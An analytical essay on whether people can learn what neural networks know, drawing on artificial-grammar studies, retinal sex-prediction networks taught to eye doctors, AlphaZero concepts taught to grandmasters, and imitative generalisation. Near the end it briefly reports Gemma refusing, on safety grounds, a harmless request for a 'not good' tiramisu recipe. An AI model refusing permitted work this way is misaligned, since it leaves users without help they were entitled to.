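The people who had memorised grammatical strings then saw 44 new strings and had to judge which ones fitted the rules. They got 79 per cent right, but could not report the rules they seemed to be using. Reber concluded that they had learned the abstract rules of the grammar unconsciously, and called this implicit learning.

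Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, accepted that people often perform better than they can explain, but doubted that the knowledge behind the performance had to be unconscious. They argued that Reber's experiments failed to meet two requirements. Researchers must ask about what people actually learned (the information criterion), and they must ask in a way that brings out all of that knowledge (the sensitivity criterion). A researcher who asks for rules may be asking about something the person never learned, and an open request for a description may bring out only part of what the person knows.

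On this view, people had mostly learned which letters go together. Someone who remembers that V is only followed by V or P can reject VSSXXVV without knowing the map. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) tested this with new strings that broke the rules in two ways. Some contained pairs of letters that the grammar never produces. Others contained only permitted pairs, but in an order the grammar does not allow. On a scale where zero means random answers, people scored 22 at detecting the forbidden pairs but only 7 at detecting the wrong orders.

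They were also aware of the pairs. When Perruchet and Pacteau asked them to rate the familiarity of individual letter pairs, only three of the 25 pairs from the memorised strings seemed less familiar than any new pair. A simple model that used only how often each pair had occurred classified strings about as well as people did, though people also paid attention to how strings began and ended.

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) found that changing the question made a similar difference in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*. They showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. People's answers contained enough knowledge to account for how well they had sorted whole strings, but the rules they gave when asked to describe the grammar freely did not.

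In 1984, Dulany and colleagues found that people could mark the part of a string that made it ungrammatical. They argued that people were using conscious rules of their own, which only partly matched the grammar. According to Sawyer, Reber's group objected that people had made up these reasons after judging the string, because the task required a reason. Nisbett and Wilson had raised the same suspicion about shoppers' explanations for choosing stockings. Dulany and colleagues answered with a computer simulation in which reasons guessed after the fact were much less accurate than the ones people had given.

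Some evidence suggests that people also learn more than fragments. Shanks and St. John discuss an experiment in which people studied strings of letters and then judged sequences of musical tones that followed the same grammar. Memory for pairs of letters should not help with tones, yet studying the letters improved people's judgements by about 5 per cent. Shanks and St. John accept this as a sign of some abstract learning, but think that what people learned might be simple regularities they could report if asked.

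A badly worded question can't as easily explain the result of an artificial-grammar experiment cited in *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field. People who said they were literally guessing still sorted 65 per cent of the strings correctly. The figure comes from only ten people, but measuring it didn't require them to state a rule. The reverse happened with the curves, where many people thought they understood an AI they could hardly predict.

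For explaining a network, it matters little whether the missing knowledge is unconscious or just hard to retrieve, because either way the person's description leaves out or misstates what they are using. The debate does suggest better ways to question people. Sawyer reports that the psychologist Nathan Brody proposed asking people for a second rule if their first is wrong, and having them choose between specific features. In the curve experiment, participants could have been asked to choose between peaks, trends and variability, so someone who wrote "upward trend" but meant a bump would have had a chance to say so.

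Better questions will not always be enough, because some rules are harder to describe than others that look almost identical. In a 1988 experiment that Shanks and St. John recount, Hayes and Broadbent had people deal with a simulated "person" on a computer. On each turn the participant chose one of 12 attitudes, numbered here from 1 (very unfriendly) to 12 (loving), and the computer answered with an attitude of its own. The aim was to make it friendly. In one version the computer's attitude was

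Oₜ = Iₜ − 2 + r

where Iₜ is the participant's attitude on that turn and r is −1, 0 or 1 at random. A participant who chose 9 would get back a 6, 7 or 8. The other version used the participant's attitude from the turn before:

Oₜ = Iₜ₋₁ − 2 + r

People learned to handle both versions. They described the first very accurately and the second very poorly, although the only difference was a delay of one turn. Hayes and Broadbent took this as a sign of two separate learning systems. Their main evidence was that a distracting second task affected the two versions differently, a result Green and Shanks later failed to replicate.

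### What a stated rule is worth

In the group with correct highlights, 21 of the good predictors named a rule, and nine of those rules were wrong. With a real network, nobody could have checked these descriptions against a known rule. Someone who believed one of the 21 descriptions because the person who gave it predicted the AI well would have been misled about four times in ten.

A stated rule is better treated as a hypothesis about the model, which researchers can test by applying it literally to new cases. If a participant says that the AI puts rising curves in class A, a researcher can sort new curves by whether they rise overall and compare the result with the AI's outputs. That rule would do little better than chance, even if the participant had predicted the outputs well. The new cases should include some on which rival rules disagree, as with the network that labels white things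 as dogs.

In 1989, Mathews and colleagues had people test one another in a similar way, in another grammar experiment that Shanks and St. John describe. They interrupted participants during training and asked them to tell an imaginary partner how to recognise a grammatical string. The advice was mainly permitted letter pairs and other short sequences. Other people then used this advice to sort strings, and did worse than the people who had given it.

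## Eye doctors taught a distinction that a network had found

A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows branching blood vessels, a pale optic disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, a small spot responsible for the sharpest vision. Eye doctors search these photographs for signs of disease, but they knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from them. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) reported that a neural network at Google could. It achieved an area under the curve of 0.97 on photographs of 12,026 British patients that were not used to train it, and the same figure for 999 American patients.

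The network gives each photograph a score for "male". The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen male image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen female one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three male images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two female images score 0.6 and 0.2. The male image scores higher in five of the six male-female pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Accuracy is a different measure. If the network labelled every image scoring above 0.5 as male and the rest as female, it would get three of the five images right, an accuracy of 0.6.

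Poplin and colleagues also produced saliency maps, in which eye doctors mostly saw the optic disc highlighted. But the maps came from smaller, less powerful networks trained separately for the purpose, so they did not show what the network that scored 0.97 relied on.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to put the difference between male and female eyes into words and teach it to doctors. They taught people to tell the two apart, but it is much less clear whether they taught anyone how the network does it.

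### Fourteen hypotheses about male and female eyes

They first trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs, about 1/540 as many as Poplin and colleagues had used. They left out diseased eyes because the network might otherwise rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. The area under the curve was 0.658 on test images from a public collection and 0.728 on test images from Vancouver General Hospital. The same network trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

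Next they looked at saliency maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and to some extent the fovea for both sexes. A second kind of picture was more informative. A program altered a photograph little by little to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. The discs faded in the female versions.

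The researchers wrote 14 hypotheses based on these pictures, each about something they could measure, such as the area of the optic disc. They treated the pictures only as inspiration, which was sensible because saliency maps can perform badly in tests.

They then measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed between the sexes in the expected direction. When they measured those nine in another 400 photographs, five still differed after a correction for running several tests at once. Male eyes had a greater total length of vessels, more branches, more nodes (the points that join the branches), greater vessel coverage in the upper quarter on the temple side, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

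| Feature | Male average | Female average | Effect size | Implied score on pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of nodes | 349 | 333 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Number of branches | 351 | 335 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Total vessel length | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Vessel coverage, upper temple side | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.19 | 55% |

The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within each sex. The last column is the share of male-female pairs that someone would get right by measuring that feature alone. Delavari and colleagues did not report this share, but it follows from their effect sizes, assuming each measurement has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both sexes. None of the five features is close to a reliable sign of sex.

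In the first round of measurement, on 100 photographs, male optic discs were clearly larger, with an effect size of 0.71. In the second round, on 400 more, the effect size was 0.12 and no longer significant. All 500 photographs came from the Vancouver hospital, which had also supplied a third of the images for developing the network, so the five differences may not hold for patients elsewhere.

### Fifteen minutes of teaching

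Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and tried to pick the male one, without feedback. They then had about 15 minutes of teaching, which consisted of a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each choice. Then everyone took the 100-pair test again.

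| Group | Before teaching | During practice | After teaching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 laypeople | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance beforehand, and both improved by about 14 percentage points. The doctors' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study by Biederman and Shiffrar on sexing day-old chicks, a job that supposedly takes long experience. Novices did as well as professionals once somebody had identified the telltale feature and explained it to them, so the hard part may be finding the feature.

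The drop from practice to test is odd. People received feedback only after each choice, so it could not help them with that pair, and they should have known at least as much at the end of practice as during it. Perhaps the practice pairs were easier, or people quickly forgot what they had learned.

The people's score of 66 per cent on pairs can be compared with the network's areas under the curve, which were 66 and 73 per cent. Picking the photograph that the network scores higher for "male" in each randomly chosen pair would give an expected share of correct choices equal to its area under the curve. The photographs should be of the same kind, though. The network's own results differ by seven points between the two collections, so the choice of images could easily put people ahead or behind.

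Delavari and colleagues describe people and the network as "on par", and consider this consistent with people having taken over "all the knowledge leveraged from the CNN" (a convolutional neural network, the type they used). I don't think equal scores support that. Suppose the network gets 70 of 100 pairs right and a person gets 66. They might agree on anywhere from 36 to 96 pairs, depending on how many mistakes they share. The match also depends on the network being weak, since 66 per cent is far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reported.

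### A fact about eyes or a fact about the network

The test after the teaching marked people's answers against the patients' actual sex. To test whether people had learned the network's decision process, it should have marked them against the network's outputs. A network with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 ranks 27 per cent of male-female pairs the wrong way round. Someone who had copied it perfectly would lose marks for its mistakes, while someone who had learned a better method would score higher and appear to have learned the network's process better.

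The hypotheses have the same problem. Measuring vessels in 400 photographs can show that male eyes have more branches, but that measurement doesn't involve the network. When Poplin and colleagues' result first circulated, some ophthalmologists half-jokingly wondered whether the network was picking up traces of mascara. If it was, researchers could still notice some vessels in its saliency maps, guess that men have more of them, and confirm the guess in new photographs. They could then teach this to doctors and raise their scores to 66 per cent, even though the network was using mascara.

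The altered photographs are better evidence than that. The program changed them to raise the network's output for "male", and vessel-like tubes kept appearing, so vessels probably have something to do with the output. But the program changed the whole picture at once, including in ways that nobody could interpret. The result does not isolate the effect of the number of branches, and it gives no reason to think the tubes alone would have had the same effect.

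The study also leaves uncertain how much people learned from the descriptions, because everyone received both the presentation and the practice with feedback. People can learn a cue from feedback without any instruction, as they did with the jagged curves.

The effect sizes give a reason to take this possibility seriously. If the five features were independent of one another, a person who measured them all exactly and combined them in the best way would get about 65 per cent of pairs right. The real maximum is probably lower, because the numbers of nodes and branches largely measure the same thing. Yet people who judged by eye scored 66 per cent. They may have noticed other differences during practice, or the test pairs may have been easier than a typical pair from the 400 photographs. The choice of images matters a great deal, since the effect size for branches was 1.07 in the earlier set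 of 100. Two more groups, one with only the presentation and one with only the practice, would have helped to settle the question.

### Measurements chosen by doctors, and a harder quiz

Eye specialists in Japan had already looked for sex differences without using a network. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, photographed 112 healthy young volunteers and took about 40 measurements already familiar from eye research. Women's photographs were greener and bluer around the optic disc, their discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. A formula combining seven of the measurements scored 77.9 per cent at telling women from men.

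This figure is an area under the curve, although Yamashita and colleagues call it an accuracy rate. The difference matters because 76 of the 112 volunteers were men, so always answering "man" would have been right 68 per cent of the time. People chose and measured the features, and a statistical program used them to classify the photographs. No human judged any photographs, despite the paper's title.

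They acknowledge that they did not intend to trace the exact "thinking process of AI". Delavari and colleagues criticise them for testing so many measurements on the same data without correction, and point out that it is unclear whether AI uses the same features. That second criticism also applies to Delavari and colleagues' own five features. Their study did start from pictures of a network, but they had no comparison list of hypotheses written by someone who had not seen the pictures. Perhaps the network's main contribution in both studies was to show researchers that there was something to find.

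Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied to Yamashita and colleagues in a published comment with the same title, and they did test a network, which was 82.9 per cent accurate. They slid grey squares across 120 photographs and recorded how the output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly changed the output in 80 per cent of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula (the region around the fovea) did so in about half. This led them to inspect the vessels near the disc, and they found that the angles between certain vessels differed between the sexes.

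Dieck and colleagues also tested a guess about the network's rule. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a fine pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so if the network relied on that pattern, it should not classify them as female. It classified 33 of 36 of their photographs as female, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

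Their teaching was less successful than the teaching in Vancouver. In an online quiz, 210 people read a tutorial on the vessel angles and other visible features, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then classified 50 more. They averaged 54 per cent, slightly better than chance, and the best scored around 70 per cent. Single photographs are harder to judge than pairs, but 54 per cent on single photographs corresponds to only about 56 per cent on pairs, assuming the same bell curve as before and no bias towards either answer.

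Dieck and colleagues also compared people with the network image by image. They found no significant correlation between how confidently people and the network classified the photographs correctly. The equal totals in the Vancouver study do not include this comparison, which provides no evidence that people had learned to judge eyes as the network did. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network was also using features that nobody had identified.

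### Changing the eye and watching the output

To find out whether the Vancouver network uses the five features, researchers would have to change them one at a time in the photographs. They could lighten the ring around the optic disc in male images by a typical difference between the sexes, without changing anything else, and check whether the output moves towards "female". They could also erase some vessel branches from male images and add extra ones to female images. Each edit would need a control, such as an equally large change in brightness elsewhere in the image, because a network may react to any unfamiliar alteration. People who had taken the 15-minute course could then take a counterfactual simulation test, in which they would predict how each edit changes the output and be scored against the network's actual outputs.

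Several studies of other networks offer a partial explanation. In *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020) used software to paint over all the vessels in a large collection of retinal photographs from Korea, then retrained their network on the altered images. The area under the curve for sex fell from 0.97 to 0.68, whereas painting over the fovea lowered it only to 0.88. The retrained network could have learned to use other features in place of the vessels, but it largely failed to do so. Vessels therefore carry a lot of information about sex that is hard to replace, and the original network very probably relied on them. But painting over a vessel removes its length, width, colour and angle together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

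*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a network that Korot, Pontikos and colleagues built with Google's code-free software, which had an area under the curve of 0.93. On photographs from a London eye hospital, it was right for 85.4 per cent of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4 per cent of eyes with a diseased one, which suggests that the fovea matters too. It was also right for 77 per cent of British photographs that specialists had rejected because they could not see the vessels, optic nerve or macula well enough, and in which a person would struggle to count vessel branches.

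In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They trained a classifier for sex, which reached an area under the curve of 0.939. They also trained an image generator that could redraw a photograph with one visual attribute stronger or weaker, then looked for the attributes that changed the classifier's output most. A panel of experts examined the redrawn images and described what had changed.

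For sex, one attribute was how clearly the vessels of the choroid, the layer beneath the retina, showed through. Making them more visible pushed the output towards "male". The panel thought earlier research would predict the opposite, and suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation might be distributed unevenly between the men and women in the collection. The result does fit the redder male eyes that Yamashita and colleagues had measured, since they attribute the red colour to the same vessels. Even if the panel is right and the link is a quirk of the data, the finding about the classifier holds, because changing the image changed the output.

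In another of their examples, a classifier that detected low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye gave higher scores when the generator thickened the eyeliner. The experts' explanation was that low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and that women wear more eyeliner. This would teach a doctor something important about the classifier but nothing new about blood.

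Lang and colleagues warn that their method does not establish causes in the body. It is also an imperfect test of the classifier, because an edit meant to change one attribute may change others as well. The experts could not put some of the edits into words, so they had no description to teach anyone, even though they could see what changed in the animation and the classifier clearly responded to it.

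*A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (Su, Meidinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of disease rather than sex, showed how much the two kinds of fact can differ. The researchers converted the vessels in a photograph into a few hundred curves, altered the curves and had an image generator draw the result as a new photograph. They then ran a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on the altered and unaltered versions.

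Total vessel length was the most useful of 20 vessel measurements to a separate statistical model that predicted the disease. Its correlation with disease was −0.36, so diseased eyes tended to have a shorter total length. How much the vessels twisted had a much weaker correlation, 0.09. The classifier, however, responded much more to twisting than to lost length. In 97 images it had rated as probably healthy, deleting 30 per cent of the vessel segments changed its average output by about one percentage point, while twisting the vessels as strongly as the experiment allowed raised it from 6 to 69 per cent.

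Short vessels did indicate disease in these eyes, but anyone who concluded that they also moved the classifier would have been badly wrong. However, the effect depended on severe twisting, since half as much raised the output by only 14 points, and deleting segments at random may not resemble the way disease shortens vessels. Even so, the five features from Vancouver still need this kind of test.

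Better image generators will not automatically provide it. Wakefield-Skorniewska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces*, trained generators that take the patient's sex as a setting, but switching that setting could alter every feature that goes with sex at once. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) raises the related concern that edits meant to add signs of disease to cross-sectional scans of the retina can disturb the thickness of its layers and other subtle features that identify the patient. Researchers therefore need to measure what else an edit has changed.

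In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to predict sex from retinal photographs of people with diabetic retinopathy. The networks achieved areas under the curve of 0.72 and 0.75. The saliency maps mostly highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers hypothesize that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but they say that the maps do not show which features the networks use.

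The gap between human measurements and networks has not closed either. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that a formula with 42 measurements reaches 80.4 per cent in people over 40, against 97 per cent for AI. Eight years after the original finding appeared, they still describe the features behind the AI's predictions as elusive.

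## Chess grandmasters taught concepts taken from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from the internal activity of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move. Delavari and colleagues, who taught doctors about eyes, instead marked answers against each patient's actual sex, so their test did not involve the network.

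AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses those outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, found that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's activity after training. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. Looking for known concepts can't reveal unknown ones. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people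 lacked, and see whether people could learn them.

### Finding a concept inside the network

For any chess position, the activity of one layer of AlphaZero is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each neuron's number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and picture it as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron.

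To find a concept vector without any human labels, the researchers compared moves that AlphaZero chose with moves it rejected:

1. They ran the search from a position and took the line of play that AlphaZero rated best, along with several worse lines, some of which branched off a few moves later.
2. They ignored pairs of lines with nearly equal ratings, because the choice between those might be arbitrary.
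3. They recorded the layer's activity after each move in each line.
4. They looked for the simplest vector that scored the best line at least as high as the worse ones at every step.

In symbols, for a single worse line, the last step is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the activity after move t of the best line, z⁻ₜ is the activity after move t of the worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero. If the point of a plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

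This invented example uses a layer with three neurons. It requires the best line to score at least 1 higher, because a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written.

| Step | Activity in the best line | Activity in the worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 1, −2 |
| After move 2 | 4, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, −1, 2 |

The simplest solution is (1, 0, 0). The first neuron is more active in the best line after both moves, while each of the others is more active after only one of them.

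Schut and colleagues concentrated their search on layers 19 and 23 of AlphaZero, which have 16,384 neurons each. They chose these layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions produced 8,269 independent patterns of activity and the human positions produced 7,857. In layer 23, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The two layers they examined in between showed almost no difference.

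### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them by trying to teach them to another network. For each concept, they collected prototypes, other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but picked the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

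Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less on the concept's prototypes than students trained on those prototypes did, so the choice of examples mattered. However, the prototype-trained students also did better than the other group on random positions, so they must have learned something generally useful as well as whatever was specific to the concept.

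To find novel concepts, the researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured ideas it had learned late in training. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main patterns of activity in human games, and again from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

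The novelty filter selects concepts that fit AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. A plan that players already know from analysis but seldom risk in a game might therefore pass, even though it isn't new to people. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may combine familiar ones in an unfamiliar setting.

### Four world champions and 13 concepts

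The four participants ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reports that each had won a world title in open classical, open blitz or women's classical chess. Schut and colleagues left the players' names off the scores and comments.

Each player first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for the same puzzles, without being scored. This was the only teaching they got. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never described the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

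| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The last two columns of the fourth player's row don't match in the published version, which gives a gain of 6 points. The counts imply 9.)

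One puzzle involved White's ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5, then retreated to e3 when Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White is still better, though the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

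In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to d2, and in one continuation White then advanced a pawn from in front of its own king. The grandmaster, who had missed both ideas, called the queen move "useful" but said that aiming for the pawn push was "not natural". This player's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four. Players also called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described the solution to another puzzle as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

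The bishop's detour and the queen move have no obvious common feature. Schut and colleagues suggest that both exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes and improve the placement of White's pieces, but they admit that this description may miss part of the concept. Nobody assessed how well the players' comments described it. Saenko's claim about explaining a network would require people to state a concept, but the study tested only whether they could use one.

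### Whether the players learned the concepts

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The gains are encouraging, but four people are a small sample, and the first player accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved.

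That standard error looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, can't average 0.85 with a standard error below about 0.32. The gain might still be significant, since it could be as much as 2.7 standard errors. But leaving out the ties, players improved on eight of ten concepts, and ten tosses of a fair coin would give at least eight heads about 5.5 per cent of the time. Neither calculation accounts for the 13 results coming from only four people.

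The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Every player saw AlphaZero's solutions to the concept puzzles, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final test. Schut and colleagues also mention priming, the possibility that the players just learned to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely with grandmasters, who routinely look for hidden ideas. Still, a player who had seen a dozen surprising solutions might well distrust the first move that came to mind, and that alone could help on puzzles chosen from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

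The experiment with student networks included a comparison group trained on random positions, which the experiment with grandmasters lacked. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions and then taken the same final test. The test could also have included puzzles for concepts a player hadn't studied. If players improved equally on those, they had picked up AlphaZero's general style. Positions that look similar but call for an ordinary move would show whether players knew when the concept applied or were only copying a type of move.

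*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) did include a control group, though for a simpler task. In some populations, the first generation could learn from machine players, and later generations learned from earlier people. The control populations contained only people. The machine-taught populations earned about 405 more on the task's reward scale in the first generation (95 per cent interval 293–514) and 229 more in the fourth (72–407). The study also measured how often people's moves matched the machines' usual choices and how many people could describe the strategy, which was to accept losses deliberately. The chess study measured only how often moves matched.

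The chess test scored grandmasters against AlphaZero's moves, so it is a form of forward simulation, unlike the test in the retinal study. But the players were trying to find the best move, and AlphaZero's move is usually the best or close to it, so a player who simply got better at chess would match it more often. Testing players on positions where AlphaZero and an equally strong program choose different moves would help to separate knowledge of AlphaZero from knowledge of chess.

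The grandmasters never saw the concept vectors, which only determined the positions they studied. A vector that distinguishes good lines from bad ones may also correlate with AlphaZero's choice of move without causing it. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports an intervention that strengthened concepts inside the network, but only concepts that people had already labelled. There is only indirect evidence that the 13 concepts the grandmasters studied influence AlphaZero's play.

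### Notes that people believe and can use

Schut and colleagues taught by example because they had no reliable way of putting the concepts into words. A proposal from AI safety research, imitative generalisation, would involve searching for the words. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of the idea, which came from Paul Christiano. It is intended for models that learn from more data than anyone could read. People can't check such a model's answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Imitative generalisation is meant to produce the answers people would give if they had learned from all that data too.

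Let D be a set of examples, each consisting of an input x and its correct label y, and let z be a set of notes on how to do the labelling. The aim is to find the notes

z* = argmax_z [ log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z) ]

where the sum runs over all the examples in D. P_H(z) is how probable people think the notes are, before seeing the data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that someone using the notes would give to the correct label. The best notes are therefore both credible and useful for prediction. Since people can't judge every candidate on every example, models learn to imitate their judgements and do most of the scoring. People then use the winning notes to label some new examples, and another model learns to imitate those labels.

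Barnes's example is a collection of dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. The labellers don't know what a husky looks like. Suppose there are ten photographs and three candidate notes, with invented probabilities:

| Note | P_H(z) | Probability given to each correct label | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | 0.01 | 0.9 | −5.7 |
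| A husky is any dog in a picture whose lower half is mostly white | 0.0001 | 0.9 | −10.3 |
| A husky is a small dog with short legs | 0.05 | 0.3 | −15.0 |

The first total is log 0.01 + 10 × log 0.9, using natural logarithms. The note about short legs is the most credible in advance but predicts poorly. The other two predict equally well, so the note about a wolf-like dog wins because it is more credible. It will also work on a husky standing on grass.

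The result depends on how much data there is. If the rule about white pixels were easier to apply and gave each correct label a probability of 0.99, it would score lower than the other rule after ten photographs but higher after 100 (−10.2 against −15.1), because the prediction term grows with every photograph and the credibility term doesn't. Human judgement can exclude a bad rule only if people find it implausible enough or the data include some huskies without snow.

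One objection is that notes can make people accurate without describing what any network does. The note about wolf-like dogs would help people predict the outputs of a network that detects snow, as long as the huskies were pictured on snow. In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked how the scheme differed from training a model to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for suspicious explanations. Barnes replied that nothing would force such explanations to match the model's reasoning. In imitative generalisation, by contrast, people use the notes to make the predictions, so the quality of the notes directly affects the answers.

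This is a good way to get trustworthy labels without understanding the original network, because people using the notes replace it. It does not explain that network, and the replacement may also be worse. Barnes points out that people may recognise dogs better from pictures than from any description, that searching through long texts is difficult, and that it is unclear what instructions would let someone predict how a protein folds.

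Barnes therefore considers another version, in which z is itself a neural network with written labels on its parts. The same objection applies, because someone could label a snow detector as a husky detector and get the same score on the training pictures. Barnes hopes that people would find the labelled network implausible if, for example, they saw a part labelled "snow" activating the part labelled "husky" with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. But they would notice this only if the snow detector were labelled correctly, so the method depends on whether people can name parts of a network correctly.

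Another difficulty is that Barnes's formula favours notes people find credible, while the novelty filter selected chess ideas unlike those in human games. At least one of these ideas seemed unnatural to a world champion. Advice to provoke a pawn move and then give up the queen would probably get a low credibility score. Good predictions on enough positions could make up for that, and chess players can also test the advice by playing it out. In fields where checking is slower or data are scarcer, favouring credible notes could exclude the knowledge people don't yet have.

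### New words for what a model has learned

Some concepts may be hard to write down because people have no word for them, so Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently, so even when a model seems to have a concept such as "good answer", it probably isn't quite the human one. Using the ordinary word hides this difference, while a new word at least reminds researchers that they still have something to find out.

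Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so they added a new word and trained only its numbers. To capture what Gemma rates as a good answer, they had it write several answers to each request and score them. They then trained the new word so that asking for an answer described by that word made Gemma more likely to give the highest-scoring answer and less likely to give the lowest-scoring one.

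The word worked, but its effect was modest. Gemma gave its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for extremely "good" ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones. It wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for a "good" one, but refused on safety grounds when asked for a "not good" one. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, which suggests that they were bad answers by its own standard.

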